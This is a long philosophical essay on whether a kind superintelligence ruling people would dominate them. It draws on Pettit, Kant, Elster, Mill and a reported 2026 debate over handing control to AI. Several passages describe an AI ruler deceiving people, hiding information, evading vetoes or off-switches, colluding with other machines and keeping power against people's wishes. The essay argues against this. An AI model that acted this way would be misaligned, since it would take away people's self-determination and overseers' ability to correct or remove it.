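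Luck's example may still give a good reason to want a ruler that is able to interfere in people's private lives. If humans could switch the machine off, they would do so before attacking, so only a machine they couldn't control would save the aliens. A machine strong enough to stop a war fleet could also stop two people from marrying. The example gives no reason, however, to want the machine to interfere in this way.

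A republican could add that humanity dominates the aliens in this story, since they have no say in what it does to them. An alliance that represented both sides could check humanity's power without putting a master above everyone. But the alliance would come too late to protect civilisations that humanity attacked before making contact.

Luck's other example comes closer to paternalism. Anca Gheaus argues that parents dominate their children and that it would be wrong to prevent this completely. To make sure that no parent could misuse this power, somebody would presumably have to watch every family constantly, and children would lose intimacy and good care. She thinks society should choose whichever way of raising children involves the least domination. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children.

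Gheaus's argument justifies only as much domination as some important good requires. Children also outgrow their parents' power, and courts can remove children from parents who badly abuse that power. A superintelligence that nobody could remove would have a kind of power that we don't give parents. To use her argument, defenders of such a ruler would have to name something people need that a removable ruler couldn't provide. Preventing Luck's war might qualify, but advice about jobs wouldn't, because a removable ruler could give the same advice.

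### Whether the ruler's knowledge matters

Pettit distinguishes two reasons to worry about people who can interfere with us. They may be likely to do it, and they have power over us however unlikely they are to use it. If the ruler knows what is good for people and wants it for them, it is much less likely to harm them, but it has just as much power over them.

A superintelligence's knowledge may even make its domination greater. Pettit thinks an agent must know about its power in order to dominate anyone, and a fully informed ruler would know exactly what it could do to each person. Sparrow's argument assumes that the machine's intelligence lets it defeat attempts to control it. So although ignorance and malice make a human ruler more dangerous, knowledge is part of what enables a superintelligence to dominate people.

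However, if everyone knew that such a ruler was perfectly kind, they would seem to pass Pettit's tests for freedom even though the ruler dominated them by his definition. They would have no good reason to fear it and nothing to gain by flattering it. The man with a prison next door could be sure that it wasn't hostile to him. Sparrow predicts that people would pander to a superintelligence in case it turned against them. That is likely if they can't be sure of its motives, but then their fear comes from that uncertainty.

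In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Niko Kolodny (2025) calls the complaint about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns. People want protection from others who might invade their bodies or property, and they object to ranking below others in a social hierarchy. He thinks the second concern explains most of what republicans dislike about masters.

Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, describes a gentle giant who could do whatever he liked to the people of a nearby community, but has no wish to and goes to live on a hill. Republicans generally say that he dominates them. Kolodny doesn't think he makes them his inferiors, because he never uses his power. Many people would probably agree with Kolodny about the giant, but a superintelligence that managed people's careers would use its power all the time.

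Kolodny also argues that domination, as republicans define it, is impossible to escape. A person's neighbours could overpower her if they joined forces, so they would seem to dominate her already. Pettit and Frank Lovett answered an earlier version of this charge in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019). Pettit now replies that a group that might form is different from an agent that already exists and can interfere. Drivers share a plan to avoid collisions but have no shared plan to attack cyclists, so they don't, as a group, dominate cyclists. This reply seems right, but it doesn't exempt a superintelligence, which would be a single agent with plans of its own.

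Kolodny's own theory might give people less reason to object to rule by a machine. Kolodny thinks that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors and inferiors. He isn't writing about AI, but on this view a superintelligence that nobody controlled might not make anyone an inferior, while one that obeyed a company's directors would place the directors above everyone else. That is a good reason to worry about the directors, but it would be strange if people lost their complaint as soon as the directors lost control of the machine and it kept giving the same orders.

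Pettit objects to Kolodny with an example from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the problem, Pettit says, it would be solved if Torvald were entirely well disposed to Nora and perhaps regretted his power. Pettit thinks Nora also needs the law to change.

Suppose two countries each have a superintelligence that gives the same advice and makes the same decisions. People in the first country could dismiss it but never do, and people in the second couldn't. Everyone is equally happy. The people in the second country still lack something, because what happens to them is ultimately up to somebody else. But it isn't obvious how much that matters, and Sparrow needs it to matter a great deal to outweigh the benefits of a friendly superintelligence, which might cure most diseases. He allows that we might have reason to become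 its pets in some circumstances. Comparing us to slaves doesn't settle how bad that would be, because much of the horror of slavery comes from violence and forced labour.

### Whether a different design would help

A person can know more than others without having power over them. Pettit describes lifeguards whom a council hires to watch a beach, with plans for a few emergencies, such as a current carrying a swimmer out to sea. The lifeguards would dominate the bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, but not simply because they were better swimmers. A superintelligence with powers as limited as the lifeguards' could know more than everyone else without dominating anyone.

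A veto could have the same effect. If the ruler needed the woman's permission to act on her career, it would still know better than she did, but it couldn't overrule her. The veto would have to cover deception as well, since she can't object when the ruler hides a vacancy she has never heard of. It would also have to work when the ruler wanted to ignore it. If the ruler merely chose to respect her veto, she would be like the wife with the kind husband. In the off-switch game, a machine that knows what is good for an imperfect person does better by ignoring her switch, so a fully informed ruler might well want to get round her veto.

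Individual vetoes wouldn't work for public decisions, because anyone could veto their own taxes. People would have to control the ruler together. Wilson (2024), reviewing Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*, lists three kinds of control that Kolodny thinks people need over officials. They must be able to decide who holds office, overrule what officials do, and give instructions that officials actually follow. However clever it was, a superintelligence under all three kinds of control would be more like a civil servant than a Grand Inquisitor.

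A right to leave would help only if people had somewhere to go. Pettit thinks citizens should be able to stop their state from keeping them in, although everyone has to live under some state. If one superintelligence governed the whole planet, people who wanted to leave would need land it could not enter, because it could go back on a promise to stay out.

Republicans have traditionally divided power so that different parts of a government check one another. Several superintelligences might check one another too, unless they joined forces. In Pettit's example, hostile racists who fill a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him in telling the newcomer to leave. Superintelligences that could predict one another's behaviour might easily reach the same position. Even if they never joined forces, people with no power of their own would depend on their masters staying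 deadlocked. People would be safer if they controlled something that every machine needed, such as electricity, so that no machine could win a dispute without human support.

All of these designs need at least one limit that a superintelligence can't get round. Sparrow follows writers such as Yudkowsky in assuming that there is none, though he calls this "an article of faith" in their literature. If they are right, a superintelligence will dominate people regardless of its constitution. But the claim that it could get round every limit is a prediction about machines, and Pettit's theory gives no evidence for or against it.

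### A ruler that keeps its distance

The philosopher of religion John Hick thought that even a perfect ruler would have to keep its distance if it wanted people to act for themselves. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), he argued that people couldn't be free in relation to God if he had created them in his immediate presence. Anyone who could plainly see an infinitely good and powerful being would hardly be able to decide whether to trust it. So, on Hick's account, God puts people in a world that looks as if there might be no God, so that any who come to him do so freely. Hick called this "epistemic distance", a distance in knowledge rather than space. The Inquisitor makes a similar point as a complaint when he tells Christ that Christ refused to come down from the cross because he didn't want to enslave people with a miracle.

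A superintelligence could copy part of this by staying out of people's decisions unless they asked for help. That would reduce the passivity that Mill feared. But Hick was trying to explain why God allows suffering, and he thought people needed real dangers to become brave and compassionate. A ruler that applied his whole argument would let children die of diseases it knew how to cure. A kind ruler would more likely cure the diseases and stay out of people's marriages.

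A father's leaving the room wouldn't satisfy Pettit, because the father can come back whenever he likes. Hick's kind of distance could even make domination worse, because it works only if people are unsure whether God is there, and citizens can't contest what a ruler does unless they know about it.

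## Whether such rule could be hidden, or agreed to

The Inquisitor's subjects don't contest his rule, because they don't know what it is. He tells Christ that people have never been surer of their freedom, although they have handed it over to the Church. A superintelligence could presumably keep a secret at least as well as he does. It could control which job openings people heard about and whom they met, and let them think they had found their jobs and spouses by themselves.

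### Kant's test of secrecy

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposes a test for plans that affect other people's rights. A plan is unjust if it can succeed only in secret, because everyone would resist it if they knew. Kant's best-known example is rebellion. Conspirators have to hide their plan to overthrow a king, while the king can openly threaten to execute rebels, so Kant concludes that rebellion is wrong, even against a tyrant.

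Few people now accept that conclusion, and the example suggests that the test can go wrong because what people have to hide depends partly on how weak they are. Kant partly admits this when he says that a plan can pass the test and still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. A superintelligence that could defeat any resistance could announce that it would choose everyone's spouse, and then do so. The Inquisitor fails Kant's test because the truth might start a revolt. A superintelligence would fail it only if people could successfully resist it, or if its plan depended on their ignorance for some other reason.

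It also matters whether the test applies to single acts or to policies. The police can't tell a gang which of its members is an officer, but a parliament can debate in public whether to allow undercover officers at all. A ruler could announce that it would sometimes hide things from people for their own good, without revealing what it was hiding. The woman would then know there might be vacancies she hadn't heard about. If she and everyone else could end this policy and chose to keep it, she would have much less to complain about.

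### Government House

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was more accepting of secrecy. He was a utilitarian, who thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argues that it can be right to do something secretly that would be wrong to do openly, for instance because other people would imitate it badly. A few enlightened people might therefore follow subtler rules than the ones they taught everybody else. Sidgwick adds that they should also keep secret the opinion that secrecy can make an act right.

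Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), he and the economist Amartya Sen use the name for an arrangement in which a utilitarian elite controls a society where most people may not share the elite's beliefs. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams objects that it is indifferent to social transparency, which means that a society's institutions don't depend on people misunderstanding how they work.

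Colonial governors were often wrong about what was good for the people they governed, and secrecy made their mistakes harder to correct. That complaint doesn't apply to a fully informed ruler, but the complaint about transparency still does. If the woman blames bad luck for never hearing about a job, she may decide to send out more applications or move to a bigger city, and neither will help. The ruler has given her a false picture of the life she is trying to manage.

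Secrecy also leaves the ruler with a dilemma. Suppose people fully understood what it was doing and had time to think it over. If they would accept its rule, it could tell them and get their actual agreement, so it would have no need for secrecy. If they would reject its rule, it would be using secrecy to avoid hearing a refusal from people who knew everything it could tell them, including how happy it would make them. They would be like Bob, who understood the doctor's case for a feeding tube and refused it.

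The ruler might say it must hide its rule because people would accept it eventually but would riot first. That could justify a delay in telling them, as a doctor may wait until a patient has recovered from an anaesthetic before giving her bad news. It would not justify never telling them.

### Benefits that depend on not knowing

A better answer to the dilemma is that some benefits disappear when people know where they came from. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses states of mind that people can't reach by aiming at them. Someone who tries to fall asleep keeps herself awake, and someone who tries to be spontaneous won't be. But one person can sometimes bring about such a state in another who doesn't notice the attempt. A father teaching his daughter to ride a bicycle lets go of the saddle without telling her, and she keeps riding because she thinks he is still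 holding it.

The girl would agree, on reflection, that her father should let go, so his secrecy isn't hiding a disagreement. If he announced it, she would panic and fall off. People can therefore approve of something that works only if they don't know about it at the time.

Deception may be necessary less often than it seems. Doctors long assumed that a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, would help only patients who believed it was medicine. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave placebos to some of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome and told them the pills were placebos. After three weeks, 59% of them reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the patients who got no pills. The trial was small and short, and the patients had volunteered for a study of mind and body, so they may have been unusually ready to believe that placebos work.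 But if an honest method can work where doctors thought they had to deceive patients, a superintelligence would probably find many more such methods.

Hidden help can also undermine the good it is meant to provide. Suppose the ruler arranges for the woman to win a job so that she will believe in her own abilities. She hasn't beaten the other applicants, whereas the girl on the bicycle really is riding.

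The father can also tell his daughter as soon as she stops, and she will probably be delighted. If she isn't, she can ask him to warn her next time. A ruler could likewise hide particular things for as long as it had to and tell people afterwards. It couldn't use this excuse to hide the fact that it ruled them, because its rule would have no end after which it could tell them.

### Contented subjects

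Suppose the ruler reveals everything after thirty years, and nearly everyone is glad that it took charge. Elster gives a reason to be careful about counting their approval in its favour.

The title of Elster's *Sour Grapes* comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, and doesn't realise that this is the reason. This differs from learning, in which he would try the grapes and dislike them, and from deliberately training himself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. Elster asks utilitarians why a society should measure its success by how far it satisfies people's wants if those wants have already shrunk to fit what the society offers.

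He suggests ways to tell the difference. If the fox eats the grapes once somebody lowers the branch, it never really disliked them. But a person who has lived in both the country and the city and prefers the country will probably still prefer it when she can move again. And if someone is free either to do something or not to do it, a lack of options can't be what made her want to do it.

The ruler could test whether the woman is really content to let it manage her career by giving her back control for five years and seeing what she does. This test might work well for careers, but it can't work for the government as a whole if nobody can remove the ruler, because then nobody can try living without it.

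Elster doubts that human rulers have much power to create such preferences on purpose. He thinks oppressed people mostly resign themselves on their own, because resignation makes their lives easier to bear. A superintelligence might be able to create these preferences deliberately, and then people's approval would be even weaker evidence. In a late essay, Bernard Williams holds that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. A ruler that had chosen what everyone read for thirty years would struggle to meet this condition, even if everything they read was true.

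The ruler could reply that it promised to make people happy, and they are happy. If hedonism is true, it doesn't matter how they became happy. Elster's argument doesn't refute this reply, but it does mean that the ruler can't also appeal to its subjects' agreement.

We also cannot disregard people's contentment just because their circumstances shaped what they want. Many people who become disabled come to value lives they once dreaded, and Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), objects to dismissing their testimony as adaptation. People in democracies likewise learn at school that democracy is good, but they can read its critics, move to other countries or vote to change the system, so their approval has survived some opportunities to reconsider it.

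### Asking people, and guessing what they would say

The Inquisitor's subjects thought they were obeying Christ, so they never agreed to what he was actually doing, just as a patient who agrees to have her appendix removed hasn't agreed to lose a kidney. His claim that they brought him their freedom voluntarily therefore doesn't show that they consented to it.

An honest ruler could ask the woman whether it may manage her career. If she knows roughly what it is proposing, can refuse and says yes, she has actually consented, and managing her career is no longer paternalism on Gerald Dworkin's definition. But if the ruler is going to take over whatever she answers, her "yes" is no more consent than a robbery victim's agreement to hand over his wallet.

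A fully informed ruler might think it needn't ask for people's consent because it already knows what they would say. Philosophers call what people would agree to if asked hypothetical consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he found out that it was valuable, nobody can use that to make him sell it at that price on Wednesday.

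David Enoch gives hypothetical consent a more limited role in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He thinks people mean two things by autonomy. They mean sovereignty, or having the final say over one's own life, and non-alienation, or living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. Only actual consent respects sovereignty, but hypothetical consent can matter for non-alienation. A surgeon who has to treat an unconscious man can't give him the final say, but she can avoid doing something he would find abhorrent.

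Enoch's distinction helps explain why the ruler's knowledge seems both relevant and insufficient. A ruler that knows what everyone would agree to can make sure that nobody's life conflicts with what they care about most. But the woman is conscious and can answer for herself. If the ruler acts on a perfect prediction of her answer instead of asking her, she doesn't get the final say.

### Ulysses and the slave

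Someone can also consent in advance to being overruled. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. He begs, they tie him tighter, and few readers would say they wrong him. Some psychiatric patients make a similar arrangement while they are well, asking their doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they object then.

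Humanity could ask a superintelligence for something similar. People know that governments sometimes start disastrous wars, so they might ask the machine to block any order to launch nuclear weapons, including orders they would later beg it to carry out. This is probably the best way for a ruler to overrule people with their consent.

But Ulysses specified the danger, and his crew untied him once the ship was past the island. A general transfer of power isn't limited to a particular danger and has no end. Ulysses also expected the song to damage his judgment, whereas people can change their minds for ordinary reasons. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise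 not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. He has become more conservative without any damage to his judgment, and it isn't obvious that she should still follow his younger self's wishes.

A country that asked a superintelligence to rule it in 2040 and asked it to stop in 2070 might be like Ulysses or like the Russian. The superintelligence would have to decide which, and whether it stayed in power would depend on its decision.

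In *On Liberty*, Mill considers an even more complete transfer of power, a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave, and argues that the law should not enforce it. Mill usually respects a voluntary choice because it is evidence that the person wants, or can at least tolerate, what he has chosen, and because letting people pursue their own good usually works best. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act. This defeats the purpose of letting him choose, so Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require allowing it.

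Mill's position looks odd for the most famous opponent of paternalism, since a man who sells himself into slavery may know exactly what he is doing. Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought a free society would let people sell themselves. But a court that refuses to enforce the contract still lets the man work for his master for the rest of his life. It only refuses to force him back if he wants to leave.

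On that reading, Mill's argument allows people to follow a superintelligence's recommendations for life, but it rules out using their initial consent to override later refusals. A ruler's kindness doesn't answer this, because a man who sells himself to a kind master still gives up all future use of his liberty. The ruler's superior knowledge answers only the part of Mill's argument that relies on people's choices as evidence of what is good for them.

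Mill also discusses a proposal by the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt that contracts involving personal services should bind people only for a limited time. A law handing power to a machine could likewise lapse every ten years unless people renewed it. This would help only if the machine couldn't keep power after the law lapsed.

### People who refuse, and people not yet born

Even if nine people in ten agree to the ruler, the tenth has not consented. Democracies often bind people who were outvoted, for instance by taxing them. This seems fair partly because the losers can campaign and win the next election, which a permanent transfer of power would prevent. Some decisions also aren't the majority's to make. For example, Bob's neighbours can't authorise his operation by voting for it.

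The ruler could manage the careers of volunteers and leave everyone else's alone. This is an excellent solution for private matters, and dissenters would have little to complain about. It doesn't work for fighting wars or anything else a country has to do together.

Nobody born after the transfer will have agreed to it either. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume argues that staying in a country need not mean consenting to its government, just as a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't accept the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. In *Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine objected to an English parliament's claim, made a century earlier, to bind the nation for ever. He called "governing beyond the grave" a ridiculous tyranny and thought every generation should be as free to act for itself as the ones before it.

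Refusing a good ruler would affect later generations too. If it would have cured a cancer by 2045, somebody who dies of that cancer in 2050 might wish that her parents had voted for it. But her generation could still decide to build the ruler, whereas people born under a ruler that nobody can remove could not undo their parents' choice. This is a reason to refuse when people are unsure, though a weaker one if waiting is likely to be disastrous.

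### The handover dispute of autumn 2026

People began debating this publicly in the autumn of 2026, under the name of handover. Its most prominent defender was Scott Alexander, who had compared the state to a service provider. He would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people first determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, meaning roughly that it had the goals they wanted (quoted in Teslo, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo replies that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

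Teslo's question applies to Alexander's word "our". The people who satisfied themselves about the AI would presumably be a few thousand engineers and officials, and everyone else would have to trust their judgment. Even if those few thousand were right, they would have agreed to its rule on behalf of eight billion people.

*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios article by Madison Mills published on 25 November (2026), described a similar view inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. By her account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even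 unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than anyone. People who hold this view point to self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once statistics show that they are safer.

She also quotes Amodei saying in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But she reports that he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that he had often argued for human control in public and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Readers can't tell from unnamed sources how many employees hold the view, and employees' opinions are not company policy.

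Amodei answered the same day. The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said that a central authority's efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. His objection applies even to a ruler that governs better. Axios stood by its report.

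Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it do a task. He thinks that letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases, but that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, for instance to limit job losses.

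The distinction is a good one, and it resembles the difference between working out a dose of warfarin and deciding whether to take the drug. But enough tasks can add up to governing. Suppose an AI drafts a country's budget every year, and the ministers sign it because they can no longer follow the reasoning or find anything wrong with it. By doing this task, the AI also decides how the country spends its money. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics. A country could reach that point without hiding anything from its citizens or asking for their consent.

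Amodei's competitors also spoke up for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a handover of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. All three leaders publicly oppose handover, at least under that name. They would have reason to say so whatever they believed, because some AI leaders, Mills reports, worry that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a public backlash.

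Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz disagrees, and finds that Amodei's denial matches what he has consistently said in public. Critics had pointed to an Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

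Both could be partly right. Amodei may sincerely oppose handover and still be building something that leads to it. Garrison Lovely (2026) makes this sort of complaint in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, saying that no one voted to have machines replace people, "nor would they if given the chance". Companies don't normally need a vote before they make something, and nobody voted for cars, but a ruling superintelligence, unlike cars, might make later votes pointless.

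### Whether handover is good or only inevitable

Some people who expect a handover don't want one. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. He said its arrival was something "we cannot stop at this point", and that AI rule would still be much better than everyone dying.

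Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks this attitude is common. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he called it a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people agree on this because they sense that it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He told Mills, however, that some people do think handover is good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is the lecture in essay form, with a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

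Anyone who argues that handover would be good has to show that people would be better off and deal with the objections about authority, respect and domination. Showing that handover is inevitable requires neither, but it doesn't justify handover. It also doesn't show that people have agreed to it, just as the residents of a town don't agree to a flood because it is certain to come. Inevitability may still affect what people should do. If some machine is certain to rule, it makes sense to prefer a kind one, as Teslo's engineer does, but that preference isn't consent to being ruled.

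The engineer predicts that somebody will build a superintelligence and that any superintelligence will end up in charge. Ball disputes the second prediction. He argues that someone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago, and heard what today's AI can do, would have expected far more unemployment than there is. That is a fair point against people who made such forecasts, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because today's systems are not superintelligences. Ball concedes that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, many basic tenets of liberalism might have to go "out the window".

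Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, also thinks people can stay in charge, with help from AI systems that monitor other AI systems. In Mowshowitz's account, Barak admits that this will fail on the present path. The approach would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

Mowshowitz accepts something close to the second prediction. He thinks the only real alternative to handover is not building superintelligence. In his view, the AI companies mostly know that people don't want handover, but they have nothing better to offer, and they talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that a solution will turn up.

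If Mowshowitz is right, people have to give or refuse consent before anyone builds the machine. Afterwards, it might still ask whether they wanted it to rule, but they could no longer make it accept the answer.

### What the public wants

Surveys give some idea of how people would answer now, at least in the United States. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results:

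| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Teslo points out that the respondents were rejecting the hopeful scenarios, not the ones in which AI kills everyone. That makes the survey more useful than most for judging whether people would consent to a kind ruler. But respondents may have doubted that the hopeful scenarios would last. If they pictured a machine that might turn on them, they weren't rejecting the fully informed ruler, which by definition would never do so.

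Other surveys ask about AI in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five of them and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in every survey, though the numbers vary with the wording. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the answer in between. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 55% to 77% of respondents in five national polls said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These answers concern chatbots and jobs as much as superintelligence, but over half of the voters in a study described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) were against companies building superintelligent AI at all.

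Younger voters may be more open to the idea. Beliefnet reports a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by the pollster Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank. The survey found that 41% supported giving an advanced AI system the authority to control most public policy decisions, while 49% strongly opposed it. Support was 55% among young conservatives. The question was about policy, not jobs and marriages, and people may answer a pollster differently from how they would vote in a binding referendum.

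Still, 41% is a lot of people, and in twenty years it could be a majority. A referendum could then give the ruler the actual consent of everyone who voted for it, but not of those who voted against it or of its supporters' children. And if Mill is right about slavery, a woman who voted for the ruler at twenty-five should still be able to change her mind at fifty.

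## Whether anyone could tell that the ruler knows

Before voting for a superintelligence to rule them, people would want to know whether it understood what was good for people and cared about them. The fully informed ruler is assumed to do both, but voters would have to judge by what the machine said and did, and by what its makers told them. The people who build or accept the ruler could therefore make mistakes even if the ruler never does.

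### The argument from recognition

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A ruler that knows what is good for people may look to them just like a ruler that is merely sure it knows.
2. If people can't tell these rulers apart, they have no good reason to believe that theirs is the one that knows.
3. People should let a ruler overrule them for their own good only if they have good reason to believe that it knows what is good for them.
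4. So people shouldn't let a ruler do this, even if it does know.

The Inquisitor illustrates the first premise. He is certain that most people can't bear freedom, and he has suffered for his belief. He could have made the same speech if he had been right, so listeners can't tell from it whether he knows.

The engineers who install a ruler might know more about it than the public, but they can deceive themselves. An engineer who has worked on a machine for ten years and owns shares in the company that makes it has strong reasons to want it to be ready to rule.

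The conclusion is about what people should accept, so it doesn't show that the ruler would be wrong to take over. Suppose a police officer without his uniform or badge tells a driver to get out of her car because there is a bomb under it. There really is a bomb, but she has never seen him before and a car thief might tell the same story, so she locks the doors. He then breaks the window and drags her out. Both of them have acted reasonably. A fully informed ruler could likewise have good reason to overrule people who had good reason to resist it.

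To show that the ruler itself lacks justification, we would need another premise, such as Raz's requirement that subjects be able to find out who has authority over them. The officer's case also depends on an emergency. But people deciding whether to build a superintelligence can't consult its knowledge in advance, so what they should do depends on their own evidence.

The second premise is too strong as it stands. If nearly every machine that people might build would know what was good for them and care about it, they could reasonably trust one without being able to test it. Let $p$ be the chance that a new machine is of this kind. Suppose such machines always pass a certain test, and other machines pass it with probability $q$. After a machine has passed, the chance that it knows and cares is

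$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}.$$

If $p$ is 10%, passing raises the chance only to 11% when other machines pass 90% of the time, but to 92% when they pass 1% of the time. If the machines look alike, $q$ is 1 and people learn nothing from the test. Repeating it won't help if a machine that can pass once can pass every time.

### What a proof can settle

In mathematics, $q$ can be almost zero. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

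Nobody has to trust Alpöge or Claude to accept the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after checking four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one, according to two independent comparison tools.
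4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers written in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

The checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true, as Torres points out, and mathematicians may need years to understand the new ideas. People can therefore have excellent reason to believe something they could not have discovered and can't yet follow. Machines are also making it easier to apply such checks to older work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal language in 30 hours.

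But a computer will also confirm a valid proof of the wrong statement, so experts in number theory had to check that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. They could do this because they already agreed on what the hypothesis says. A superintelligence might prove, from a theory of well-being and a large amount of data, that a certain job would be good for a certain woman. Anyone could check the proof, but a hedonist and someone who believes in an objective list of goods would still disagree about whether it showed that the job would be good for her, because they disagree about what well-being is.

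### Forecasts and track records

Most experts can't offer proofs, so outsiders judge them by results. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses how to do this in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Most people can't follow the calculation behind a forecast of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anybody there that day can see whether it happens. Similarly, patients who know no pharmacology can find out how many people recovered on a drug.

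A ruler's forecasts of happiness are partly like this. It could write down how it expected the woman to feel after a year in a job, seal the forecast, and let her take the job. If it did this for a million people and was nearly always right, they would have good reason to believe its next forecast.

But the ruler couldn't build up such a record by overruling people, because hiding a vacancy from someone also hides what would have happened if she had taken the job. It could instead run an experiment in which it managed the careers of a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and left the rest alone. After ten years, everyone could see which half was happier on average. They would still have to decide how much happiness matters compared with choosing one's own career, which no result could settle.

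A good record in one subject may also be weak evidence of ability in another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" but "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its general index of AI ability.

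A superintelligence would have fewer gaps in its knowledge than people do, since by definition it greatly exceeds them in nearly every domain. But a gap in its understanding of what makes a life good could last for generations, whereas people would quickly notice a gap in its chemistry because experiments would fail.

### Taking a moral expert's word for it

Philosophers have long debated whether people should accept moral claims on someone else's word. Sarah McGrath points out that we can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we can check a supposed moral expert's opinions only against moral opinions that we or others already hold. A slave owner in 1750 who tested advisers this way would have rated lowest the one who told him to free his slaves.

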